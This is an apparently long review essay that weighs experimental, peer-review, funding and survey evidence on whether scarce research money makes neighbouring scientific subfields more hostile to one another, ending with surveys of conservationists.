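In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found, contrary to their own expectation, that people compete more fiercely with members of their own group (the in-group) than with members of other groups (out-groups). Biologists had already seen this pattern in animals such as banded mongooses and beavers.

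Their main experiment was an online game for two players, an attacker and a defender. Each starts with 10 units, each worth one minute of the average wage in the player's country. Both secretly decide how much to spend on the contest, and they lose whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they have left. For example, if the attacker spends 4 and the defender 3, the attacker ends up with 6 + 7 = 13 units and the defender with none. If both spend 4, each keeps 6. The players' combined earnings are highest if neither spends anything.

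The researchers recruited 12,863 people in 51 countries. Each made 27 decisions as attacker and 27 as defender, without learning the results. In each role, one opponent came from the player's own country, 25 came from other countries, and one was a stranger of unknown nationality. People spent more against compatriots, by about 0.35 units in attack and 0.28 in defence. The difference was small, worth about twenty seconds' wages in attack, but it went in the same direction in every country. People also spent more against opponents from nearby or culturally similar countries than against those from distant ones.

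In a second study, 552 people in Nairobi played the game against members of their own ethnic group, members of another, and strangers. They again spent more against their own group, although the difference was statistically clear only for defence. It made no difference whether the two groups had a history of violence, as the Luo and Kikuyu do. A third study, with 401 people in Britain, replicated the original result.

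The fourth study recruited a new British sample and added a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. (The paper gives the sample size as 400 in one passage and 300 in another.) People sent and returned more money to compatriots, but they also attacked compatriots harder in the contest. How much someone favoured compatriots in the trust game didn't predict how hard they fought them in the contest. A scientist could therefore share data with close colleagues and help them, yet still be harsh when competing with them for a grant.

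#### How good is the evidence on scarcity?

Romano and colleagues link the effect to perceived scarcity. In the third study, participants rated how much competition with each country, including their own, affected their well-being. Statistically, these ratings accounted for nearly all of the effect (0.232 of 0.254 units). In the fourth study, the ratings also predicted extra spending against compatriots, though the evidence was clearer for attack than for defence.

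But these are correlations, and the participants answered the question after they had played. Some may have fought compatriots harder for another reason and then rated the competition as stronger because they had. The question was also about competition rather than shortage, and someone can feel strong competition from compatriots in a rich country with plenty of jobs.

The fifth study was meant to provide causal evidence. The researchers put 552 people into arbitrary groups of four and let them pay to reduce the earnings of a member of their own group and a member of another. For some participants, the highest earner in each group would get a personal bonus, while for the others a lottery decided who got it. The competitive bonus had no effect on these attacks. Participants attacked lower earners more in their own group than in the other group, but attacked higher earners more in the other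 group than in their own. None of the five studies varied the total amount of resources available.

The effect also vanished when people could choose whom to compete with. In one experiment, participants picked an opponent from their own political side or the other side for a dot-counting contest, and they showed no preference for their own side. In the attack-and-defence game, participants were no more likely to spend nothing against an outsider than against a compatriot. The effect concerns how hard people fight once they are in a contest, and it doesn't show that they seek contests with members of their own group.

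It's unclear who counts as a neighbour in science. An ecologist and a geneticist belong to different subfields, but both are biologists. If the discipline matters more to them, the study suggests that closely related subfields will fight hardest. If the subfield matters more, the worst fights should be inside each one, as in the Tampere nursing department, which banned one of its own schools of thought. We can't tell from the study which is right, because nationality is a much larger and more anonymous category than either.

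### Herders on poor pasture

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation*, studied real differences in scarcity among 120 herders in southern Namibia. Half came from an area with good grazing and half from an area that produces less than a quarter as much plant matter per hectare. The herders didn't cause this gap, which comes from differences in soil. They all belonged to the same ethnic group and spoke the same language.

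In the joy-of-destruction game, two anonymous players each received 10 Namibian dollars. Either could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money, but gained nothing by doing so. In another game, groups of three decided how much of 10 dollars to put into a shared project that paid everyone.

| | Poor pasture | Good pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the partner's money | 40% | 23% |
| Same, among those who expected the partner to destroy theirs | 93% | 69% |
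| Same, among those who didn't expect it | 22% | 7% |
| Average contribution to the shared project | N$4.73 | N$4.45 |

Spiteful destruction was 1.7 times as common in the area with poor pasture as in the other area (rounded up to twice in the paper). Cooperation was about the same in both areas, and the small difference was well within what chance could produce.

Based on the percentages, about 15 people on poor pasture and 16 on good pasture expected their partner to attack. So herders on poor pasture were no more fearful than those on good pasture, but they were more likely to destroy money whether or not they expected an attack.

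*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of games like this one, describes other evidence that fear matters. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. When both players had this option, 78 percent of pairs or players (depending on how one counts destruction) ended up in the destructive outcome, but nobody used it when only one player could. Other studies find some destruction by people who have nothing to fear, usually between 10 and 16 percent.

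The Namibian result has some weaknesses. It compares only two areas, which may differ in unmeasured ways. Without controls, the difference between them is significant at the 5 percent level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), although it survived controls for herd size and other characteristics. The partners came from the same small settlements, so the study measured spite between neighbours rather than between groups. The pasture in the poorer area had been bad for decades, so the study concerns chronic poverty rather than a new shortage.

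Saleh (2020), which Jeon and Mago also review, studied separate groups of Syrian refugees. Refugees in camp districts with fewer facilities destroyed more of other people's money, and they destroyed more when the other person came from a different district. This second result is closer to hostility between subfields, and it contradicts the nasty neighbour pattern. Jeon and Mago also find that ethnic or political identities tend to increase attacks on outsiders, while arbitrary group labels don't.

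### Stress that makes attacking pay

De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022), in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, had groups of three compete in a laboratory, with one group attacking and the other defending. Each person started every round with 20 units and decided how many to give to the group's effort. If the attackers gave more than the defenders, the attackers divided whatever the defenders had left.

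In some rounds, whatever a player kept back had a 40 percent chance of being destroyed. In the first experiment, with 210 people, this raised the average attacker's contribution from 7.8 to 11.0 units, and the attackers' success rate rose from 39 to 76 percent. Defenders hardly changed what they spent. Attackers ended up poorer despite winning more often, because they spent so much and lost part of what they kept.

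The treatment also gave participants a stronger financial reason to attack, so the result is weaker evidence that hardship causes aggression than it first appears. A unit kept was now worth only 0.6 units on average, while anything won from the other group was safe. In the contest model, this lowers the cost of effort and leaves the prize unchanged, so selfish players should fight more. De Dreu and colleagues make the same point and calculate how much selfish players would spend on attacking. Attackers exceeded that level by 2.4 units without the risk and by 3.8 with it. By these figures, self-interest explains a little over half of the increase. The rest may come from stress, which participants did report, or from a stronger sense of solidarity.

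The second experiment, with 252 people, varied how risk was distributed within the attacking group. Groups attacked more when their members faced different risks (20, 40 and 60 percent) than when everyone faced a 40 percent risk. Even members with a 20 percent risk gave more than people in the equal-risk groups. They had less to gain from attacking, so self-interest can't explain why they gave more, but group loyalty might.

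A research funder could create a similar incentive by accident. If a department expects to lose any money it hasn't spent by the end of the year, it has little to lose by spending that money on a campaign for a bigger share. An ordinary cut doesn't have this effect, because researchers get less money but can keep what they get.

### Do people behave worse when they have less?

Researchers have also studied the broader question of whether scarcity makes people dishonest. *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 44 studies with 6,921 participants. Acute scarcity was associated with more cheating and similar conduct. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations for lack of money, 0.39 for hunger or thirst, and 0.32 for reminders of scarcity alone. Low social class, the measure of chronic scarcity, had almost no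 effect (0.02).

This fits the idea from research on civil war that sudden shocks are more dangerous than lasting poverty. But the analysis appeared as a preprint, and a 2024 review co-written by Elbæk still cited it as one. His later experiments also suggest otherwise. In *Resource scarcity does not make your cheat*, a profile by the Danish research foundation AUFF, he says that his methods were more robust than those of earlier studies and that acute scarcity did not increase cheating. Elbæk and Mitkidis's *Honestly hungry* predicted that hunger would make people cheat for money and found that it didn't. *Resource constraints lead to biased attention but decrease unethical behavior* (Børsting, Elbæk and colleagues, 2024) reports less misconduct under constraint.

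*Does resource scarcity increase self-serving dishonesty?* (2023) compares data from more than 44,000 people in 47 countries and finds no more dishonesty in poorer countries than in richer ones. In a separate survey, most of the 658 respondents believed that people in poorer countries were more dishonest. This is a reason to be careful with scientists' own explanations of conflict, since "they attacked us because money was short" may sound right to both sides whether or not it's true.

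Relying on the 2021 estimates now would be a mistake. Even if they were correct, cheating an experimenter out of a few coins is very different from trying to close down a neighbouring field.

### When scarcity makes people more cooperative

In some experiments, people cooperate more when they have less. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scarcity and Cooperation*, gave Chinese students a task in which they had either about one token or about ten, and needed at least one at the end to earn a reward. Between rounds, the students could contribute money to a common pool. In the first experiment, with 60 students, when most other players were generous, those short of tokens contributed 58 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those with plenty. When most others were selfish, both groups contributed about 22 percent of the time. A second experiment, with 54 students, had a similar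 result.

The third experiment, with 70 students, used rewards to signal what the group approved of, so it may have measured the effect of the rewards instead of the effect of a norm. The paper also reports identical test statistics and degrees of freedom for several checks in the second and third experiments, which can't be right because the samples differed in size. A more basic limit is that the students were short of tokens but shared money, which they were not short of, whereas a field short of grants has to share the grants themselves.

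Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, argue that people under scarcity concentrate on getting the missing resource back, so scarcity's effect on prosocial behaviour depends on whether cooperation would help. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed company cooperated more in a contribution game, while people who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less. Civai and colleagues attribute this difference to cooperation being able to bring back company but not freedom. Their argument is close to Sherif's view of shared goals.

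The same review finds that scarcity usually increases favouritism towards one's own group, with some exceptions. Thai rice farmers favoured their own group more after the harvest, when they had plenty, than before it, and Guatemalan coffee farmers did so more during the harvest than before it. Civai and colleagues suggest that people in small, similar communities all expect to need help some day, so they are kinder to outsiders in the lean season. This may well be true, but the explanation was fitted to both results after the fact and still needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

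It may also matter whether there is still enough for both sides after resources shrink. In *Ingroup favoritism overrides fairness when resources are limited* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2022), 58 participants divided time between a member of their own team and a member of another. Each recipient needed about 10 seconds to solve a maths problem. An equal split gave both a fair chance when there were 25 or 20 seconds to divide, but gave each too little time when there were only 15.

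Participants accepted splits that favoured their own team more often than splits that favoured the other. The gap was 38 percentage points with 25 seconds to split, 40 with 20 and 45 with 15. Favouritism grew mainly between 20 and 15 seconds, when there was no longer enough for both teams, but that increase didn't pass the study's stricter test for multiple comparisons. The result is still tentative evidence that cuts become more divisive when they threaten a field's ability to function.

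Scarcity could also make an attack less likely to be punished. In two experiments in *When resources run short*, people under scarcity were less willing to pay to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly. When funding is scarce, senior scientists might be slower to restrain colleagues who behave badly towards another field, even if the number of such colleagues stayed the same.

### The Art Exhibition Game

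The closest laboratory model of peer review is the game in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), in which 144 participants designed images on a computer over many rounds. They submitted each image to one of three exhibitions, and other participants scored it. Images with high enough scores went on display and earned money. In the competitive version, participants with images on display in the same exhibition split a fixed sum. In the other version, each received a fixed payment, so one participant's success did not reduce another's earnings.

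Competition made reviews less fair. Reviewers also agreed less with one another and rejected more images. One benefit was that participants produced more novel and varied images, which fits Hagstrom's argument that competition drives scientists towards different problems.

To check the reviewers' judgments, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings of the images from people online who weren't in the game. These raters didn't find the images made under competition significantly more creative. The extra rejections didn't raise the average quality of the images on display, because reviewers turned away more good work along with the bad. If grant review works as this game did, a falling success rate doesn't mean that a funder is paying only for the best proposals.

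The experiment manipulated how rewards depended on other people's success, which is only one part of what happens in a funding shortage. The participants were individual artists without subfields, so the game can't show whether reviewers would spare their own field and mark down the neighbouring one, or do most damage to the people whose work is closest to theirs. Judging pictures also leaves more room for honest disagreement than judging most scientific work. In another laboratory game, players solved test problems that had right answers and accepted or rejected each other's solutions. The paper's title gives the main finding: *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*.

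### From strangers to colleagues

Scientists differ from most of these participants in ways that could make them either more or less hostile.

Competing subfields deal with each other repeatedly. In Abbink and de Haan's game, pairs who got through the first round without an attack were much less likely to attack later, and the study of English scouts suggests the same. Two subfields that share a department have years to build trust, though they can also accumulate grievances in that time.

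Scientists often judge each other anonymously, which probably makes conflict between them worse. Jeon and Mago report that in the original joy-of-destruction game, players destroyed a partner's money 8.5 percent of the time when the partner would know who had done it, and nearly 40 percent of the time when the loss might also have been bad luck. Similarly, an applicant whose proposal is rejected can't tell whether the reviewer was hostile or just strict.

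Committees could make destructive choices more or less likely. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, the rate of destruction rose from about 4 to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to an individual. It fell again when members had to justify themselves to one another.

Unfair procedures may also turn people against colleagues who had no part in them. In an experiment by Grosch and Rau (2020), some participants did a job and received nothing because the payment rule discriminated against them. They destroyed more of their paid co-workers' money than unpaid participants did under fairer rules. If scientists react the same way, a field that loses money through a process it considers rigged might attack the field that gained instead of the funding agency.

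Participants in these experiments also risk only a few dollars, while scientists can lose a laboratory or a career. Masclet and Rebière (2023) found slightly less destruction with real money than with hypothetical money, but the same overall pattern. This is reassuring for small sums but provides little evidence of how people would behave when competing for a ten-year grant.

The experiments' measure of hostility is the hardest part to apply to scientific subfields. A herder who pays a dollar to destroy five dollars of someone else's money is clearly being hostile, but a geneticist who gives an ecologist's proposal a low score may simply think it's weak. Balietti and his colleagues could distinguish hostility from honest judgment because they had thousands of outside ratings of the same images, and funding agencies almost never have anything comparable.

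## Funding records and peer review

Funding agencies and journals keep records of how scientists judged each other's work when grants and careers depended on the result. These records contain many scores and decisions but little about motives. They show fairly clearly that reviewers treat work from their own area differently from other work. There is much less evidence on whether reviewers judge neighbouring fields more harshly when funding is scarce.

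### Schools of thought on grant committees

In 1991 the sociologists David Travis and Harry Collins described grant committee meetings they had observed at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. Critics had long accused such committees of cronyism, meaning that members favoured their friends or their own universities. Travis and Collins thought another bias mattered more, which they called "cognitive particularism". Reviewers tended to favour proposals from their own school of thought.

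Some committee members knew about this and tried to correct for it. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from the article. One member dismissed some referees as "a club" that was behind the times. When every report on another proposal came from a single camp, a member called the referees a "mutual admiration society" and asked for more reports.

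The bias Travis and Collins described can take money from a neighbouring school of thought even if nobody intends harm, because the budget is fixed. But Wang and Sandström (2014), in *Defining the Role of Cognitive Distance in the Peer Review Process*, point out that Travis and Collins did not establish how common the bias was or how much damage it did.

Answering those questions requires a measure of how close two researchers are. One of Wang and Sandström's measures compares the references they cite. In their example, author A cites six references 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 times, and author B cites them 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

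(2×3 + 2×3 + 1×1 + 1×1) / √(10 × 22) = 14 / 14.8 ≈ 0.94.

The distance is 1 minus this, or about 0.06, while two people with no references in common are at a distance of 1. Wang and Sandström add that two researchers who are close but have never worked together are probably competitors. So a reviewer who is "close" to an applicant could be her natural ally or her main rival.

Sandström had already used shared references to study a large Swedish programme, the Linnaeus grants. Groups that lost had better citation records than the winners but fewer connections to the reviewers. This looks like favouritism, but the result was preliminary, and the losing groups may have submitted weaker plans despite their better records.

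### Which way the bias runs at the NIH

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) examined almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score these applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

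Li compared applicants at the same NIH committee meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, whose qualifications are similar. A simpler comparison would be misleading because good scientists get more citations and also deserve more grants. Li estimated each application's quality by counting citations to papers on the same topic that the applicant published soon afterwards. She could do this even for rejected applications because NIH applicants often propose work that they have nearly finished.

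Reviewers were biased in favour of work close to their own. In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent. Teplitskiy and colleagues give the published figure as 2.2 percent. Reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in their own area. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of this expertise slightly outweigh the harm from the bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent.

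Li's draft includes a simple model of a reviewer who may be biased for or against work in her own area. Let U be the value of spending the money elsewhere. An unbiased reviewer recommends an application if its expected quality is above U, while a reviewer with a bias B recommends it if its expected quality is above U − B. If U is 70, a reviewer with B = 5 recommends work from her own area if she expects its quality to be above 65. If she saw the applicants as competitors, B might be −5, and she would require a quality above 75. Li's estimates imply that B is positive on average, which is evidence against widespread sabotage of close rivals, although a minority of reviewers could still be hostile.

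NIH institutes fund applications almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out, so an application funded through favouritism displaces one just below the funding cutoff. The reviewer may never have heard of the displaced applicant. Social identity theory predicts this kind of favouritism.

The NIH converts each application's score into a rank among the applications that the same committee reviewed. A committee therefore can't win more money for its field by giving every application a good score. As a result, subfields that share a committee probably compete more with each other and less with distant fields.

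### Why a low score need not be hostile

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school, where 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals without knowing who had written them. The organisers assigned the proposals at random from a total of 150. Across the range of distances between reviewers' expertise and the proposals, scores differed by about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale.

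Boudreau and colleagues found that scores fell steadily the closer a proposal was to the reviewer's own work. This held for nearly all reviewers, and seniority made no clear difference. Reviewers were not especially harsh on the very closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also highly novel. Both patterns would be expected if reviewers were protecting their territory, since those proposals would threaten their own work most.

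Their explanation is that experts notice more problems. A specialist may see that a measurement won't work, while someone from a neighbouring field sees only an interesting question. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out hostility in ordinary review, because its reviewers didn't know the applicants' names and so had less opportunity to act on a grudge against a particular laboratory.

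Knowing applicants' names may also help explain why the two studies disagree. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone. Scientists may favor colleagues whose work they know but judge familiar ideas more strictly. The two studies alone can't show whether this is true, because they also measured closeness differently.

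The medical school's reviewers also gave lower scores to very novel proposals. Members of young subfields may therefore get low scores everywhere and blame the neighboring established field. The choice of reviewers made a large difference. Ranking proposals by the scores of the reviewers with the closest expertise, instead of by the average score, moved a proposal by about 32 places on average.

In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), Lindell Bromham and two colleagues analysed 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery programme over five years. They arranged the applicants' field codes on a tree and counted a proposal as more interdisciplinary the further apart its fields were. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding, even after the researchers allowed for each proposal's main field and number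 of collaborators.

Reviewers might have been guarding their fields' money. Alternatively, each specialist may have found faults in the half of a proposal she understood, or the proposals may have been weaker because it is hard to combine two fields well. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reviewers can also disguise hostility as legitimate criticism. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, note that criteria such as novelty and quality are vague enough to let reviewers exaggerate the flaws of work they dislike. The same vagueness lets researchers who write weak papers believe that their work has been suppressed. Clark and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Ceci and others in which ethics boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than otherwise identical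 proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently.

Double standards of this kind are better evidence than a low score. An agency could look for them between subfields by sending reviewers the same proposal under two different field labels.

### Favouritism at a journal with room for everyone

If scarcity were the main cause of reviewers' bias, reviewers would show little bias where one author's success doesn't reduce the others' chances. The journal *PLOS ONE* comes close to meeting this condition because it publishes online with almost no limit on space, accepts about 70 percent of submissions, and has reviewers judge only whether the science is valid.

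Teplitskiy and colleagues studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. They compared reviewers of the same manuscript by their distance from its authors in the co-authorship network. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), former co-authors scored manuscripts about 0.23 points higher than reviewers three or more steps away did, and co-authors of co-authors scored them about 0.09 points higher than that same distant group. In a related analysis, the predicted chance that a reviewer would recommend rejection was 7 percent for former co-authors and 20 percent for the most distant reviewers.

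Friendship could explain why reviewers are generous to their former co-authors, but they have little to gain from favoring co-authors of their co-authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore think that people who are close in the network often belong to the same school of thought and honestly agree about what counts as sound work. This would be the same bias that Travis and Collins described, in a setting with much less competition.

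For comparison, a 1997 study by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that reviewers in a competitive Swedish fellowship programme gave applicants from their own institutions a bonus of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two figures are similar, but one concerns a shared employer and the other a shared co-author, so the comparison can't show that competition has no effect. Competition did make reviews less fair in the Art Exhibition Game. The *PLOS ONE* data show that considerable favouritism can exist without much scarcity.

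Teplitskiy and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether close reviewers had been too kind or distant ones too harsh.

### Outsiders who never apply

Review records also omit researchers who stay out of a subfield. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

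After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In an earlier version of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent. Most of it came from people who had worked in other fields, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, so the subfields had probably been missing useful contributions.

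Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders out. The prospect of challenging a leading scientist seems to have been enough to discourage them. Gatekeeping may have mattered more after a star's death, since fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

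This is useful evidence of how a boundary can last without open conflict. An outsider who expects a bad reception and chooses another topic leaves no rejected proposal behind, so a closed field can appear free of conflict in an agency's files. But the study compares periods before and after a death, so it shows the effect of standing and does not test whether funding shortages make incumbents more protective.

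### How applicants describe the work of others

Proposals show how applicants describe neighbouring subfields. In 1921 the biochemist Otto Warburg sent a one-sentence application for 10,000 marks to the body that became the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main research funder. He received the money, but later applicants had to explain much more.

For *The Way We Ask for Money* (2018), Serrano Velarde read 80 successful DFG proposals, ten from organic chemists and ten from political scientists for each of 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. Competition grew over the period, and applications surged in the early 1970s, when German universities expanded, and around 1990, after reunification. Applicants increasingly justified their claim to the money. By the 1990s they were explaining who would do what, why the project was feasible and what results the DFG could expect.

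Political scientists responded by pointing out gaps in other people's work to set their own apart. One wrote in 1995 that the debate on the European Union's legitimacy remained abstract because it lacked broad data, which his project would help supply. Chemists were more likely to name partners and explain how other fields could use their results.

Serrano Velarde attributes the difference partly to the degree of agreement within each discipline, using Whitley's idea of task uncertainty. Chemists agreed on which problems and methods mattered, while political scientists had to position their work among competing traditions. If that is right, competition increases boundary work mainly where researchers already disagree about what good work is.

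The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Serrano Velarde makes no straightforward causal claim, and the two disciplines differ in many other ways. The sample also includes only successful applicants, so if reviewers rejected those who attacked neighbouring fields too openly, those attacks would be missing. Saying that existing research lacks data is boundary work, but it is very different from trying to deny anyone a grant.

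The DFG wrote in its annual report for 1976 that researchers had reacted to the tighter selection with "resignation and bitterness" and suspected partiality. Their complaint, at least as the DFG reported it, was about the selection process and not about a neighbouring discipline.

### Campaigns for particular diseases

Patients' groups each lobby for research on one disease, so they might be expected to draw funding away from each other's diseases. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the American sociologist Rachel Kahn Best used data on 53 diseases over 19 years and found that advocacy brought more federal research money to the diseases it targeted.

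One disease can gain funding without another losing it. The NIH budget roughly doubled during the years Best studied, so a disease could get a smaller share and still have more money than before. This growth makes it hard to see whether campaigns take money from each other. To find out, one would have to check whether funding for a disease falls when a rival campaign grows and the total budget stays flat.

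Best also found that advocates changed how people compared diseases by promoting measures, such as research dollars per death, that put very different illnesses on one scale. Such a measure can reveal a real injustice. It also lets campaigners for one disease argue that another is overfunded, which is harder when the case for each disease is made separately. Subfields that accept a single measure of usefulness may face the same problem.

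### Budget shocks

A sudden change in funding is a better test of the effects of scarcity than a comparison between rich and poor fields, because funding can go to fields that are already competitive. A project on 22 research areas in the life sciences, from 1750 into the twentieth century, found that resources went to the areas where competition for academic jobs was already most intense, according to Linköping University. A field with intense rivalries might therefore be well funded.

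*Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (Roebber and Schultz, 2011) reports that the success rate at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) fell from 27 percent in 2002 to between 20 and 22 percent in 2004–2008. The paper uses a simulation to explore how scientists would act in such conditions. In the simulation, when there was money for fewer than about 10 to 15 percent of proposals, the best strategy was to submit many of them. This strategy wastes time but doesn't involve attacking other scientists.

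In most versions of Roebber and Schultz's simulation, a fifth of reviewers are selfish and reject proposals that are better than their own work. Roebber and Schultz assumed this share, so the simulation can't show that scarcity produces more selfish reviewers, but it does show how a funder's rules could make the same number of them more harmful. If four reviewers read each proposal, the chance of at least one being selfish is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. When the funder requires all four to approve, one selfish reviewer can block the proposal.

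#### The NIH doubling and the squeeze after it

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the NIH budget, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. Universities hired more researchers and built more laboratories, and then the budget stopped growing. The success rate for NIH research grants fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent by 2006, even though the budget was still near its record high.

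In 2005 a funding dispute between neighbouring fields became public when more than 700 American microbiologists signed an open letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. They complained that the priority given to biodefence, which had grown quickly after the anthrax attacks of 2001, was diverting money from research on microbes that mattered more for public health. Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, replied that the biodefence money was largely new and had not come from other programmes.

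The timing fits the idea that tight money causes conflict, but the letter also had a more specific cause, which was the rapid growth of one programme next to another. The signatories wanted the NIH to change its priorities for scientific as well as financial reasons. A single well-known letter also can't show how many fields lost money in those years without protest.

#### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

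In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NIH budget by about 40 percent and the NSF budget by more than half, while protecting research on artificial intelligence and quantum computing. Congress rejected most of these cuts in early 2026, but by then the agencies had cancelled thousands of grants.

The best-known early statement by scientists was an open letter signed in March 2025 by about 1,900 members of the US National Academies, from many disciplines. The signers called on the administration to stop its "wholesale assault" on American science. They defended research as a whole and didn't ask the government to save one field at another's expense. Sherif's theory predicts this kind of cooperation when groups can recover their money only by acting together.

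The letter's audience was the public, and people who want to persuade the public have good reason to keep their quarrels private, so the letter is not good evidence that the cuts made scientists friendlier to each other. The same signatories might behave differently on a committee that has to choose between their fields. Protection for a few favoured subjects could also cause resentment later, even if it produced no public campaign against them at the time.

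Nobody appears to have measured whether hostility between disciplines rose or fell after either shock. Li's method could partly answer the question for the NIH. Because she compares applicants within the same committee meeting, a researcher with the same records could estimate the bias for each year and see whether it grew after 2003. Growing favouritism wouldn't prove hostility, but if the bias stayed the same while the success rate fell by a third, it would be hard to argue that scarcity had made reviewers more hostile to neighbouring fields.

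## Surveys and interviews of scientists

Outsiders usually learn about a dispute between scientific camps from the few people who write about it. Their colleagues may disagree with both sides and never publish anything about it. Surveys and interviews can reach those colleagues and show whether the field is really divided into camps. They are weaker evidence of how scientists treat one another, since people don't always act on their opinions or admit what they have done.

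### Thirty conservationists sort their opinions

In the 2010s conservationists argued in print over "new conservation", whose supporters wanted to protect nature largely for people's benefit and to work with corporations. Their "traditional" opponents wanted to protect nature for its own sake, mainly in reserves. Holmes, Sandbrook and Fisher (2016) looked for other views in *Understanding conservationists' perspectives on the new‐conservation debate*, interviewing 30 of the roughly 2,000 delegates at a conservation congress in France in 2015.

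The researchers used Q methodology, in which people rank statements against each other instead of rating them one at a time. Each delegate arranged 38 statements from the published debate on a grid from "most like I think" to "least like I think". The grid had room for only a few statements at either end, so a delegate who agreed with 25 statements still had to decide which mattered most. The researchers then calculated how closely each person's arrangement matched everyone else's and used factor analysis to identify groups of people who had sorted the statements alike.

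The researchers found three positions. The table shows where people holding each position typically placed some of the statements, from −4 (least like what I think) to +4 (most like what I think).

| Statement | For people, against capitalism | For nature's own sake | Close to new conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation should work with capitalism | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Corporations can be a positive force | −1 | +1 | +3 |
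| Most conservation goals require strictly protected areas | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Conserving nature for its own sake should be a goal | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Humans are separate from nature | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The published debate almost entirely lacked the first position, which favours conservation that benefits people but opposes links with capitalism and corporations. Social scientists had been criticising market-based conservation for years, but the two literatures rarely cited each other. The other two positions were closer to the published ones, but the nature-centred group cared less about wilderness than the best-known traditionalists did, and the third group put less weight on human well-being than the founders of new conservation did.

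A Q study can't show how common a view is. Holmes and colleagues chose delegates to get the widest possible range of opinion, which makes distinct positions easier to find. Even so, five of the 30 didn't fit any single position.

### The survey of 9,264 conservationists

The same three researchers and two colleagues then ran an online survey in which respondents rated a slightly revised set of 38 statements on a seven-point scale. *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) analyses 9,264 responses from 149 countries, excluding about 2,000 that were incomplete, repeated or otherwise unusable.

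The researchers looked for sets of statements on which people's answers rose and fell together. They did this separately in two random thirds of the data, then tested the result on the remaining third. They found three dimensions of opinion:

- **People-centred conservation** concerns the role of people as participants and stakeholders.
- **Science-led ecocentrism** concerns the role of science in protecting species and ecosystems, and fits the idea that nature has value of its own.
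- **Conservation through capitalism** concerns corporations, markets and economic language.

Sandbrook and colleagues compared 126 statistical models with between one and nine clusters of various shapes, and found no evidence that respondents formed separate clusters. If the published debate described the whole field, there would be two clusters, with supporters of new conservation scoring high on the first and third dimensions and low on the second, and traditional conservationists doing the reverse. Scores on the three dimensions were also largely unrelated, so a respondent's opinion of markets was a poor predictor of their opinion of ecocentrism.

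Most respondents favoured both people-centred conservation and science-led ecocentrism, which authors in the debate often treat as incompatible. Only 5.4 percent opposed people-centred conservation, and 2.3 percent opposed science-led ecocentrism. Conservation through capitalism was more contentious, with 28.1 percent opposed.

Each statement also received a polarisation score. The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 if the answers are spread evenly over all the options, and 1 if half the respondents choose one option and half choose another that isn't next to it. The most divisive statement, that displacing people to make space for protected areas is acceptable, scored only 0.42. Other divisive issues included whether conservation needs strict protected areas and whether pristine nature exists. The statement that conservation should aim to maintain biological diversity scored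 0.09.
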